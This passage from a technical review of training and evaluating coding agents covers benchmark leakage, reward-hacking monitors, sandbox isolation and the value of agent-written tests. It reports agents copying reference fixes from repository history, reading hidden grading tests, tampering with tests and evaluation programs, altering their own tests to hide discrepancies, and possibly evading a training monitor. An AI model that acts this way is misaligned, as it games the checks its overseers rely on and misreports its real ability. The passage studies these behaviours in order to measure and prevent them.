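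The audit and the second run suggest that Opus 4.8 often copied fixes it could have written itself. If 63% of its successes were copies, it had copied the fix on about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14.1 points in the second run. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a frontier model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. After they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them. An evaluator who counts every copied fix as a failure will therefore underestimate the model. In training, copying does harm even on tasks the model could solve, because the update reinforces searching for a copy and the agent gets less practice finding and checking a fix.

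The size of Cursor's drops depends on the setup. Its images predated a correction that removed later history from SWE-bench, and instructions to keep working without stopping increased attempts to find the fix. Closing the network may also have blocked legitimate help, such as documentation.

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with Qwen3.8-27B on 60 SWE-bench Pro trials. With history and network open, the agent resolved 39, or 65.0%. With both closed, it resolved 30, or 50.0%. An audit found that 19 of the 39 successes had used a leak. Some used more than one:

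| Leak | Trials |
|---|---|
| Found the reference fix in the history | 17 |
| Read the grading tests | 13 |
| Downloaded the project's source code | 7 |

The audit found no such cases in the closed setting. With 60 trials in each setting, chance could explain much of the 15-point difference. The 19 affected trials are firmer evidence because they were identified from records of what the agent did. In 13 of them, the agent had access to benchmark tests that were supposed to be hidden.

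### Leaks that stay open during training

An evaluator can correct an inflated score by closing the leak and running the benchmark again, but in training the leak also changes the model. Liu and colleagues trained a model with nine billion parameters in containers that still held the repository's history after the starting commit. About 5% of its rollouts used commands that reached past that commit at step 10, and 99% did by step 200. This behaviour raised mean reward by 0.30, on a scale where a pass scores 1. In their separate evaluation with open leaks, Qwen3.5-9B exploited them much less than a larger model did, so a low rate of exploitation before training doesn't show that a leak is harmless.

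The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in an experiment on Qwen3-32B, which tended to look at future commits during reinforcement learning in uncleaned images. The MiMo team counted keywords in the agent's commands, which measures how often the agent tried to look, not how often it succeeded.

Blocking the leak from the start may keep a model from learning to exploit it. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the environment intercepted attempts to retrieve the fix and returned a warning, both while the model learned from example solutions and during reinforcement learning. When the researchers later lifted the restriction, the score fell slightly, and they suggest that the model had never learned to use the leak well. This is one model and a small change, but in the Arctic-SWE run, where the leak stayed open, almost every rollout came to use it.

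Models trained elsewhere may already have the habit of looking for the answer. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with later history removed and the network closed. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which was only recorded doing an ordinary check of installed packages. Cursor had found the same model copying fixes in most of its attempts, so how often a model does this seems to depend heavily on its environment and instructions.

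Gui concludes that models learn the habit in leaky training environments. The Arctic-SWE run shows that this can happen, but Gui did not train any models and had no record of how the tested models were trained. The agents in Gui's experiment also could not edit or run code, so they had fewer honest ways to make progress than in an ordinary rollout.

Instructions also help. *Shortcutting the Fix* tested three open-weight models and found that telling them to construct original solutions sharply reduced the shortcuts, with little effect on their ability to solve the tasks. It still treats the instruction as an addition to isolation, because models can ignore instructions.

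### Monitoring what the agent looks up

The Qwen Team removed later commits from its training environments and turned off the network for tasks that didn't need it. The automated review described earlier, from *The Verification Horizon*, shows what the agent, a version of Qwen-Turbo, still did in them:

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
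| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix outside the environment | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieving files that contain the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Agents often searched the history, and their pass rate was slightly lower when they did, as one would expect if the later commits were gone. They rarely retrieved solution files, but when they did, their pass rate was 12 points above the average. All these correlations are weak, between −0.11 and +0.05, and they don't establish causes. An agent may search for a fix mainly when it is stuck, which would make searching look less useful than it is.

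The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that checked each rollout's commands, network use, opened files and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns. A match lowered the reward. Another model periodically reviewed recent rollouts for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the list.

On average over three benchmarks, the hacked resolved rate fell from 28.57% without the monitor to 0.56% with it. This is the share of attempts that passed the tests and also triggered the monitor. The clean resolved rate, the share that passed without triggering it, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Adding the two gives the ordinary resolved rate:

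| Benchmark | Clean, without → with monitor | Hacked, without → with monitor | Total, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The monitored model therefore passed fewer tasks in total, so a developer who watched only the ordinary resolved rate would have preferred the model that cheated more. Late in the unmonitored run, the clean rate dropped sharply while the pass rate on the tests could still look good.

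"Clean" here means only that the monitor found nothing, and training had penalised the model for triggering that same monitor. If the model learned a way to get the fix that the monitor doesn't recognise, those successes count as clean. The regular updates make this less likely but don't rule it out. A reviewer that played no part in training, or people reading a sample of the rollouts, would give a more independent figure.

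The 20-point rise also doesn't directly measure better programming. A flagged success counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task without help, and the results from Cursor and from Dan and colleagues suggest that models often could have. The monitor may have taught the model to solve such tasks itself rather than look for the fix, improved its ability to solve them, or both. Running the two versions in a sealed environment, where neither could find the fix, would help separate these effects.

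### Isolation that makes tasks impossible

Blocking network access can make a correct fix fail, because some projects' tests send data to a public website or check that links still work. Liu and colleagues found nine tasks with such tests among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had solved each of them in runs with network access, but offline the tests timed out whatever the agent submitted. The researchers excluded these nine tasks and eight others that had different defects, which left 483.

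In training, tasks like these waste whole groups of rollouts, because every attempt scores 0. Intermittent faults do more damage. If a correct fix passes in one rollout and fails in another, GRPO reinforces the actions in the first and discourages those in the second. Du and colleagues therefore give no weight in the update to rollouts that end in an execution failure, though attempts that ran out of time or steps can still count.

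Some of these faults have causes other than the network. Dan and colleagues found a task in which a test was skipped because a program was missing, and the grading program counted the skip as a failure. On 253 Go tasks, the grading program had tested the entire repository, and limiting it to the relevant parts eliminated crashes caused by running out of memory or time. The check on the reference fix catches such problems only if it runs under the same network, memory and time limits as the real grading.

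That check doesn't show whether the agent can work, since the grading container may have software that the agent's container lacks. The developer should also run the existing tests inside the agent's container, with the agent's permissions. If they fail there because a package is missing, the agent cannot tell a broken environment from a broken fix, and its own checks may fail for the same reason. Installing the packages in the image, as Du and colleagues do for the tests' dependencies, avoids this without giving the agent network access. The developer should also tell the agent about limits it cannot see. Dan and colleagues added facts such as the lack of network access or an exact package version to five task descriptions.

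Agents can still solve tasks under strict isolation. In Dan and colleagues' final set-up, the agent's container could reach only the service that runs the model, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 tasks they kept. It may have solved some of them from memory, but the agent evidently had what it needed to work.

The agent and the grading program also don't need the same access. For SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues blocked the network while the agent worked, let the grading program download missing packages afterwards, and kept all 731 tasks.

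## How a reward from hidden tests can teach an agent to check its work

An agent gets no direct reward for writing its own checks, so training with hidden tests can teach it to check its work only if those checks help it correct errors.

### From a check to a reward

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task in which the code must raise an error if the argument `real_apps` has the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only when the argument counted as true in Python, so an empty list, which counts as false, skipped the check. A test that expected the error exposed the mistake. The agent then changed the condition to check everything except a missing argument, and the test passed.

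In that system a separate agent wrote the test. Now suppose that in one training rollout a single agent writes the code, tests it on an empty list, and fixes the bug it finds, and that the hidden tests also try an empty list. The agent's check has raised its reward from 0 to 1. If other rollouts on the task failed, the update reinforces this one, including the step where the agent wrote the test. Over many tasks, rollouts with such tests pass more often than rollouts without them, so training makes the agent more likely to write them.

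The training signal for checking is indirect because every step in a rollout gets the same advantage. In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts, three pass. Two of them write the empty-list test and repair the mistake. The third gets the fix right the first time, then runs a script that prints "OK" whatever the code does. One of the five failing rollouts writes the same empty-list test but gets the repair wrong. The mean reward is 0.375, so the worthless script gets an advantage of +0.625, the same as the tests in the other two passing rollouts, while the good test in the failing rollout gets −0.375.

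Over many groups, these errors tend to cancel. A script that never affects the code appears in both failing and passing rollouts, so on average the update neither encourages nor discourages it. A useful test raises the pass rate, so on average the update encourages it. In the short run, though, the update can reinforce almost any behavior that happens to accompany success.

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team saw an extreme case while training Code World Model, which Wei and colleagues later used as the starting point for their self-play. According to *CWM* (2025), gibberish in the agent's output usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training. Later it can increase, because some rollouts pass despite containing gibberish, and the update reinforces those rollouts, gibberish included. The team stopped the increase by discarding any rollout that contained a rare word fragment the model had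 assigned a very low probability.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a report on training a coding agent from Qwen3-32B, describes how an agent can write a correct patch within ten steps without recognizing that it is correct, then keep going and edit random files. If the tests still pass, the training update reinforces the random edits too. Together AI and its partner Agentica therefore excluded from the update every rollout that ran out of context, time or steps. An agent could then earn a reward only by deciding to submit, which they argue encourages rigorous testing beforehand. In their comparison on a smaller model, this rule helped prevent the reward from collapsing, but they did not measure whether the agent tested more. The rule also removes the penalty for spending the whole budget on checks, because the 0 from such a rollout no longer enters the update.

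Scoring each step separately would teach the agent more precisely, but most steps are hard to score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for identifying which actions led to a reward, contrasts agents with mathematical reasoning. A reader can often check one line of algebra on its own, but the value of a search depends on what it returns.

### When checking pays

A small calculation shows when the reward favours checking. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. The agent writes a fix, runs one check of its own, and revises the fix once if the check fails. Five probabilities describe what happens:

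- p: the first fix is right.
- d: the check catches a wrong fix.
- r: the agent successfully repairs a wrong fix that the check caught.
- f: the check wrongly flags a right fix.
- b: the agent breaks a right fix while reworking it after a wrong flag.

Without the check, the agent passes with probability p. The check rescues a wrong fix with probability (1 − p)dr and ruins a right one with probability pfb, so it changes the pass rate by

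gain = (1 − p)dr − pfb

Let d = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.5. On a task of medium difficulty, with p = 0.5, the check turns 15% of all attempts from wrong to correct and 2.5% from correct to wrong. On an easy task, with p = 0.95, it corrects 1.5% and breaks 4.75%.

| Situation | Pass rate without the check | Pass rate with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium task, own check | 50% | 62.5% | +12.5 |
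| Easy task, own check | 95% | 91.75% | −3.25 |
| Medium task, agent can run the grading tests | 50% | 75% | +25 |

The gain is zero where p = dr / (dr + fb), which is about 0.86 here. On easier tasks, the reward penalises checking. The agent can avoid the penalty by checking less or by writing fewer tests with wrong expectations, and the reward does not determine which it learns. If f falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the check on the easy task gains 0.55 points instead of losing 3.25. The pressure from easy tasks is weak because, at p = 0.95, all eight attempts would pass in about two thirds of groups, and those groups would provide no training signal.

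On the medium task, the reward favors checking on average, but random variation between rollouts easily hides the effect. The 12.5-point difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 124 rollouts with a check and 124 without, or 31 groups of eight. Training updates the agent on far fewer rollouts than that, and an update from a handful of groups can discourage checking.

The last row of the table shows the main theoretical reason to hide the tests. An agent that can run the grading tests catches every error that would lose it the reward and never gets a false alarm, so d = 1 and f = 0. Its own checks then add nothing to the pass rate, although they could save time if the grading tests are slow. With the tests hidden, the same checks raise the pass rate by 12.5 points. The agent with access still passes more often (75% versus 62.5%), so hiding the tests lowers the pass rate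 but gives the agent a reason to learn to check its work.

A reward from hidden tests can reinforce checking only if the agent writes a check in some rollouts. Developers who want this behaviour therefore often ask for it in the prompt or train the model on examples of it before reinforcement learning.

The calculation treats d as a fixed number, but d is probably lowest for the mistakes that matter most. Tao and colleagues give the example of a bug that occurs only with an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case fixes the code for ordinary lists and then tests it with an ordinary list, so the test passes and the bug remains. More tests from the same agent may not help, since one misreading of the issue can affect all of them.

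They also measured how much test quality matters. A repair agent built on Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B resolved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without any supplied test. When a second agent built on the same model wrote a test for each task, and the repair agent could revise its patch against that test up to five times, the resolved rate fell to 57.3%. With tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol, it rose to 65.3%. The repair agent was the same each time, so the weaker tests apparently did more harm by failing correct patches than good by catching errors. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) also notes that a test with a wrong expectation can send the repair in the wrong direction.

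### How testing changed during training

Meta's report contains one of the few measurements of how often an agent runs tests during training. The CWM agent ran tests at least once in 57% of its rollouts at the start of reinforcement learning and in 74% after 4,000 training steps.

The environment has most of the features that should encourage an agent to check its work. The agent works on a real repository for up to 128 turns and can run shell commands, create and edit files, and submit. It receives a reward of 1 if all the hidden tests pass. But the team also varied the penalty for failed patches depending on how similar they were to the reference fix, and at first included the hidden test as a hint on some hard tasks. The prompt includes an instruction to verify the solution by "writing comprehensive tests".

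The team also trained the model on its own successes. Early versions struggled to complete long tasks without formatting errors, so the team ran three training cycles. In each cycle, it trained the model with reinforcement learning, sampled new rollouts, kept the good ones and retrained the original model on them before the next cycle. One selection rule favoured long rollouts that passed every hidden test without tool-use errors. Over these cycles, the resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%.

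Several things could therefore have contributed to the 57% and to the later rise:

- The prompt asked for tests, so it probably accounts for part of the 57%. An instruction that stays the same can't produce a rise by itself, but training may have made the agent follow it more reliably.
- The selected rollouts had taught the model what success looks like before the final training began. Tests take up turns, so a preference for long rollouts may also have been a preference for rollouts with tests.
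- The reward may have reinforced testing because rollouts with tests passed more often, as the causal chain predicts.
- The agent was also getting better at the work in general. The share of the files in the reference fix that it edited rose from 58% to over 66% in the same period, and an agent that finds the right file sooner has more turns left for testing.

*CWM* doesn't separate these causes, and it includes no version trained with visible tests. Such a version might have run tests at least as often, by running the ones that decide its grade. The measure also counts every test run, whether the test was new or already in the repository, and whether it exposed a mistake or could never fail. The rise of 17 points is good evidence that testing became more common, but not that hiding the tests was the reason.

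The team's choice of tasks may also have helped. The team dropped tasks that the model already solved more than 95% of the time, and later kept only those it solved between 10% and 70% of the time. They did this to learn more from each group, but in the illustration above the filtering would also remove every task on which checking lowers the pass rate.

*CodeMidas* uses a simpler reward, which is 1 or 0 from hidden tests. As training went on, the agent explored the code more and checked its work in more varied ways, including on kinds of tasks it had not trained on. Rollouts in which the agent wrote its own checks passed more often. This is an association, and progress on the task could partly explain the checks, since an agent with a nearly finished program has more to test than one that has made little progress. Here, too, the researchers trained no version with visible tests.

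The evidence from Together AI is weaker. Its team trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 tasks with reinforcement learning alone, and the resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42% in 200 steps. The reward was 1 if a selection of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests passed within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The team was surprised to find the agent thinking through edge cases and looking for the repository's own regression tests. In one published rollout, the agent reproduces the bug, fixes it, writes a detailed script to test different edge cases, and runs existing tests.

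The report calls this behaviour emergent but describes it only through anecdotes. It doesn't include how often the behaviour occurred before or after training, so the original Qwen3-32B may already have worked this way on some tasks. The example shows that an agent trained with a 0/1 reward can check its work well, but not that the reward taught it to.

### Rewarding the checks themselves

If the final reward teaches checking only indirectly, a developer can also reward the checks themselves. This requires a way to tell good checks from bad ones. The reference fix, which the developer has during training but the agent doesn't, can help with this.

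Tao and colleagues used it to train their test-writing agent. They ran each generated test on the buggy code, on the reference fix and on up to eight other patches that they knew to be right or wrong. A valid test earned nothing unless it failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix. If it did both, the reward was 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well it sorted the other patches:

accuracy = ½ (share of right patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail)

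In the earlier calculation's terms, this reward is ½((1 − f) + d), so it depends directly on the two properties that make a check useful. After training, 62.2% of tasks had a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix, up from 22.2%. The repair agent was also trained, and it then resolved 68.3% of tasks without tests and 72.6% with tests from the trained test writer. This kind of feedback had earlier lowered the score, but here it raised it by 4.3 points, though the full system also used more computing.

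Judging the agent's work more broadly may do little to make it test more. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the model under training compare pairs of its own failed rollouts on the same task, using the reference fix. Rollouts judged to have made more progress gained up to 0.15 in reward, and the others lost up to 0.15. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the average resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400 steps, but the rate of testing after an edit rose only from 0.301 to 0.311. This small change fits the design, because whether the agent had verified its result was a criterion only in comparisons of successful rollouts, and the main experiments compared only failed ones.

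Scoring every turn accurately does not show which turn deserves the credit, because a turn that brings no improvement may make a later one possible. *TCPO* (2026) therefore evaluates such a turn by the best score that follows it, compared with other rollouts of the same task at the same point.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a training method around this problem in *ReVeal*. The model works on programming-contest problems in rounds. In each round it writes a program and then a set of tests, each consisting of an input and the output it expects. An interpreter runs the program on the tests, and the model uses the results to write its next program. Gehring and colleagues had supplied public tests for this purpose, but in *ReVeal* the model had to write its own, though it could copy any examples in the problem description.

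The reward has three parts:

- The whole rollout receives 5 times the share of hidden tests that the final program passes, plus 1 for correct formatting or minus 1 for incorrect formatting.
- The first program receives the share of hidden tests it passes. Each later program receives the change in that share since the previous one.
- Each set of tests receives the share of its tests that a known correct solution passes.

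The reward for a program also goes to the tests written just before it, so tests that lead to a better program receive a higher reward. The reward for tests goes only to those tests, because otherwise the update could reinforce a bad program that was followed by good tests.

As an illustration, suppose the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests. The model writes four tests, three of them correct, and its second and final program passes 90%. The shared reward is 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, and each step receives the following total:

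| Step | Reward for the final program only | All three parts |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 5.5 | 5.5 + 0.4 = 5.9 |
| Tests | 5.5 | 5.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 6.75 |
| Second program | 5.5 | 5.5 + 0.5 = 6.0 |

Jin and colleagues used PPO, a relative of GRPO in which a second model predicts the total reward and the update depends on the difference between the actual and predicted totals. With a reward for the final program only, the tests and both programs share one total. With all three parts of the reward, the tests earn 0.75 for being mostly correct and 0.5 for the improvement that followed. Both are needed because a test so easy that every program passes it earns full marks for correctness but can't reveal a mistake to fix.

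Training covered at most three rounds, but the model kept improving when it was allowed more. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 34.8% of problems with its first program, 36.7% by the third round and 38.7% by the twenty-fifth. On CodeContests, another collection of contest problems, it reached 33.6% after 25 rounds, compared with 21.0% for a model trained to answer in a single attempt.

To find out where the gains came from, Jin and colleagues ran several versions of the model through the same rounds of programs and tests. These are the percentages of LiveCodeBench problems solved:

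| Training | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| Single attempts, no tests | 33.4 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Rounds, reward for the final program only | 32.7 | 35.9 | 36.1 |
| The same, plus reward for correct tests | 32.3 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| The same, plus reward for better programs | 30.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Rounds, all three parts | 34.8 | 37.2 | 37.7 |

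The version that rewards only the final program is the closest to an ordinary environment with hidden tests. Its model gained 3.4 points between the first round and the eighth, while the model trained on single attempts gained nothing from the extra rounds. So rewarding only the final program can be enough for a model to benefit from its own tests, provided it can write and run them during training.

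But the untrained model also gained 3.4 points by the eighth round, though its score was slightly higher in the fifth, so it already had some ability to use its own tests. Training with the final reward raised the starting level and kept most of that ability, but the scores don't show that training created it. The model trained on single attempts may simply have been unprepared for a format it had never practised.

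Rewarding the tests and the intermediate programs added another 1.6 points by the eighth round, and 3.0 points on CodeContests. Part of the gain came from revisions breaking fewer correct programs. On LiveCodeBench, 1.32% of the programs that were right at first ended up wrong with only the final reward, and none did with all three parts of the reward. The share of wrong programs that the model corrected rose from 4.69% to 5.62%. These figures correspond to fb and dr in the earlier calculation, but over several rounds instead of one. Removing the reward for correct tests slightly raised the LiveCodeBench score, from 37.7% to 38.0%, but lowered the CodeContests score, so how much that reward contributes is uncertain.

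In an earlier version of *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the final reward, which counts only the last program, made the first program less accurate late in training and the outputs longer. This reward gives the model little reason to get the first program right, as long as it can repair it later.

Another experiment mixed the trained and untrained models, using one to write the programs and the other to write the tests. After eight rounds on LiveCodeBench, they solved these percentages of problems:

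| | Untrained model writes tests | Trained model writes tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model writes programs | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| Trained model writes programs | 36.8 | 37.7 |

Better tests added 2.0 points for the untrained programmer and 0.9 for the trained one. Better programming added 5.0 points with the weaker tests and 3.9 with the better ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing and revising programs. However, the trained programmer had learned to revise in response to tests, so the two skills are not fully separate.

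The results may be harder to reproduce in a repository. A contest problem states exactly what output each input should produce, but a bug report often doesn't. During training, Jin and colleagues also checked each of the model's tests against a known correct solution, ran only the correct ones on its program, and told it which were wrong, so false alarms could not mislead it. In an ordinary environment with hidden tests, an agent whose check fails has to work out for itself whether the code or the check is wrong.

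## Whether tests written by agents improve their fixes

Hiding the grading tests helps only if the tests that agents write instead lead to better fixes. Research from 2026 suggests that the number of tests an agent writes matters little. A test helps if it passes correct fixes and fails incorrect ones, and if the agent interprets its output correctly.

### Writing more tests

Zhi Chen and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 recorded runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The first 3,000 came from a public leaderboard, where six models had each attempted every task once. All six used mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model little more than a command line. Its prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether and how.

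| Model | Runs with a new test file | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that most often wrote test files resolved the fewest tasks, but the files may not be the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing runs of the same model is also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 84.9% of its successful runs and 79.7% of its failed ones. Across all the models, agents that wrote test files ran them more often on tasks they failed to solve (6.45 times on average) than on tasks they solved (4.82), probably because hard tasks take more attempts.

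Many of these files did little actual testing. In files from the five models that wrote enough of them to compare, Zhi Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, which make a test fail if a condition is false. To write an assertion, the agent must state what it expects. Printing a value can help the agent understand the code, but reveals a mistake only if the agent notices that the value is wrong. More than half of the assertions required one exact value, and few checked for a range or an expected error.

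The researchers changed the prompt for four models and ran all 500 tasks again to see what happens when the same model writes more or fewer test files. They told two models to write at least one test file and the other two not to write any new test files or scripts.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent started or stopped as asked | Tasks resolved | 95% interval for the change, in points |
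|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the intervals include effects large enough to matter to a developer. Kimi K2 Thinking could have lost up to 6.4 points, or 32 tasks, by not writing test files, and GPT-5.2 could have gained up to 2.8 points by writing them. The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't show that test files are useless. Kimi K2 Thinking also used 49% fewer input tokens without them, a reduction that would matter in training.

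GPT-5.2's total did not change with the new prompt because it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Some of these results would probably have changed on a second attempt with the old prompt too. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, 49 successes became failures and 28 failures became successes, which is a worse result than its total suggests. But DeepSeek's original runs with test files had succeeded more often than those without, so a second attempt at those 373 tasks might have gone worse under any prompt.

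The study has other limits. Each model attempted each task once per prompt, and some of the original runs used a different version of mini-SWE-agent or a different provider. The count includes only complete Python files whose names mark them as tests, such as test.py in the pylint run. It misses a script called reproduce.py, a check typed into the command line and any use of the project's existing tests. GPT-5.2 may therefore have checked its work far more often than 2.4% of the time. The researchers also didn't train any models, so the results don't show how much test files would help an agent that had learned to write better ones.

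### What a passing test is worth

Agents usually treat a pass on their own tests as a reason to submit. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an experiment on 449 tasks in which a separate program generated the tests. Among the first patches that passed these tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed the withheld evaluation. An agent that relied on the generated tests would have submitted these faulty patches.

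Newer models have the same problem. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B at the moment when the agent first saw a test pass:

| What the agent had run | Share of runs | Patch passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests |
|---|---|---|
| The test file or module that the hidden tests belong to | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests from the repository | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
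| Could not be classified | 22% | 70% |

A passing test was better evidence that the patch was correct when the agent had chosen the relevant part of the project's test suite, though more than a quarter of those patches still failed. The figure for the agent's own scripts comes from only about 45 runs. Agents that kept working after a misleading pass seldom corrected the patch. Among mini-SWE-agent runs with a passing self-test, 25–34% had a wrong patch at that point, and only 2–6% went on to produce a correct one.

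How informative a pass on an agent's own tests is depends on how often attempts that fail those tests are also correct. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a project in stages, compares attempts at the same stage of the same task. Of the attempts that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.9% also passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 47.9% of those that ended with the agent's tests failing. In this setting, the agents' tests were only slightly better than chance at distinguishing correct work from incorrect work.

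Agents' own tests were least reliable when the agent had failed the previous stage. In those cases, only 24.5% of the results that passed the agent's tests also passed the hidden tests. Agents rarely noticed their earlier errors, so they probably built the new feature and its tests on the same faulty code. In about 140 of 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile because the agent's code had problems such as missing names or wrong types. An agent that tests its code against its own idea of the interface won't discover most of these problems.

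*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines why self-written tests miss errors. Its agents wrote finite-element programs, which calculate how an object deforms under a load. The researchers found that in 71 of 249 submissions that failed the independent evaluation, the code and the agent's reference calculation shared an unchecked assumption or error. In another 30, the agent found a discrepancy and changed the test, or its reading of the result, to make it go away. Other agents left relevant shapes and loads out of their tests, or edited the code after their last test. Because the analysis covers only failures, it doesn't show how often testing prevented them.

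### Tests that tell right fixes from wrong ones

The usual way to judge a generated test is to run it on the old code, where it should fail, and on the reference fix, where it should pass. But an agent's fix may differ from the reference fix and still be right, or it may be wrong in a way that these two runs don't test. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each set of generated tests on many patches for the same problem in *SWEPATCHTEST*. They collected 82,579 agent-written patches for 619 tasks, with an average of 45 right and 89 wrong patches per task, as judged by the official tests.

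A set of generated tests has to meet three criteria:

- It reproduces the problem, failing on the old code and passing on the reference fix.
- It accepts every right patch in the collection.
- It rejects every wrong patch in the collection.

The configuration with the best overall result, GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex, met the first criterion on 59.29% of tasks but all three on only 9.21%. The table compares it with three others:

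| Model | Reproduced the problem | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Met all three criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |

The last column is a strict standard, because one wrong verdict among more than a hundred patches fails the task. An agent at work judges only a few versions of its own fix, so the middle columns better indicate how useful its tests are. They show that false alarms were the bigger problem. GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted only half of the correct patches. If every correct patch they didn't accept counts as a false alarm, and repairs and breakages are as common as in the earlier illustration, checking would stop helping overall once the first fix is right about 64% of the time,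 instead of 86%.

These figures probably understate how well the models test ordinary bugs. Lu and colleagues removed tasks that a panel of models could reliably reproduce, which left the harder ones. A crashed or unfinished test run also counts against the tests, even though it gives the agent no verdict.

Tests often reject correct patches because they check how the code works instead of what it does. In one task from the database Redis, a script passed a number to a command in scientific notation, and the command rejected it. One correct patch changed how the script formats numbers, and another changed a conversion routine in a different part of the code. A test that runs the script and checks the stored value would accept both patches, but one that checks for a call to a particular function could reject either.

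A test can be too strict and too lenient at once. A user of the web server Caddy reported that its `default_bind` setting didn't accept more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol's test reproduced this bug, but it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, and it required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't require. It rejected 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted 49.1% of the right ones. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so the disagreement over order may be due as much to the official tests as to the generated one.

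To find out whether better tests lead to better fixes, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on recorded runs by a stronger model. The first version learned only from repair runs. The others also learned from test-writing runs, which the researchers selected in two ways. One selection used only the reference fix, and the other used the verdicts on right and wrong patches. The last three columns give the resolved rate, averaged over four attempts:

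| Training examples | Met all three criteria | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only, 1.9 billion tokens | 1.3% | 67.5% | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| Plus 2 billion tokens of test writing, selected with the reference fix | 2.3% | 69.5% | 62.1% | 49.0% |
| Plus 2 billion tokens, selected with right and wrong patches | 3.2% | 70.2% | 63.0% | 49.2% |
| Plus 4 billion tokens, selected the same way | 3.9% | 71.8% | 63.3% | 50.7% |

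All the versions trained to write tests also resolved more tasks, and the last one took about a quarter fewer steps. But they were trained on at least twice as much material as the first version. No version was trained on the same amount of extra repair examples instead, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from learning to test. The comparison between the two selection methods is fairer because both used the same amount of material. In that comparison, the better tests came with gains of only 0.2 to 1.0 points in resolved rate.

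### Training one agent to test and another to repair

Tao and colleagues rewarded test writing directly, using the reward described earlier for telling right patches from wrong ones. A separate agent writes the tests, so the repair agent can't weaken them to make its patch pass.

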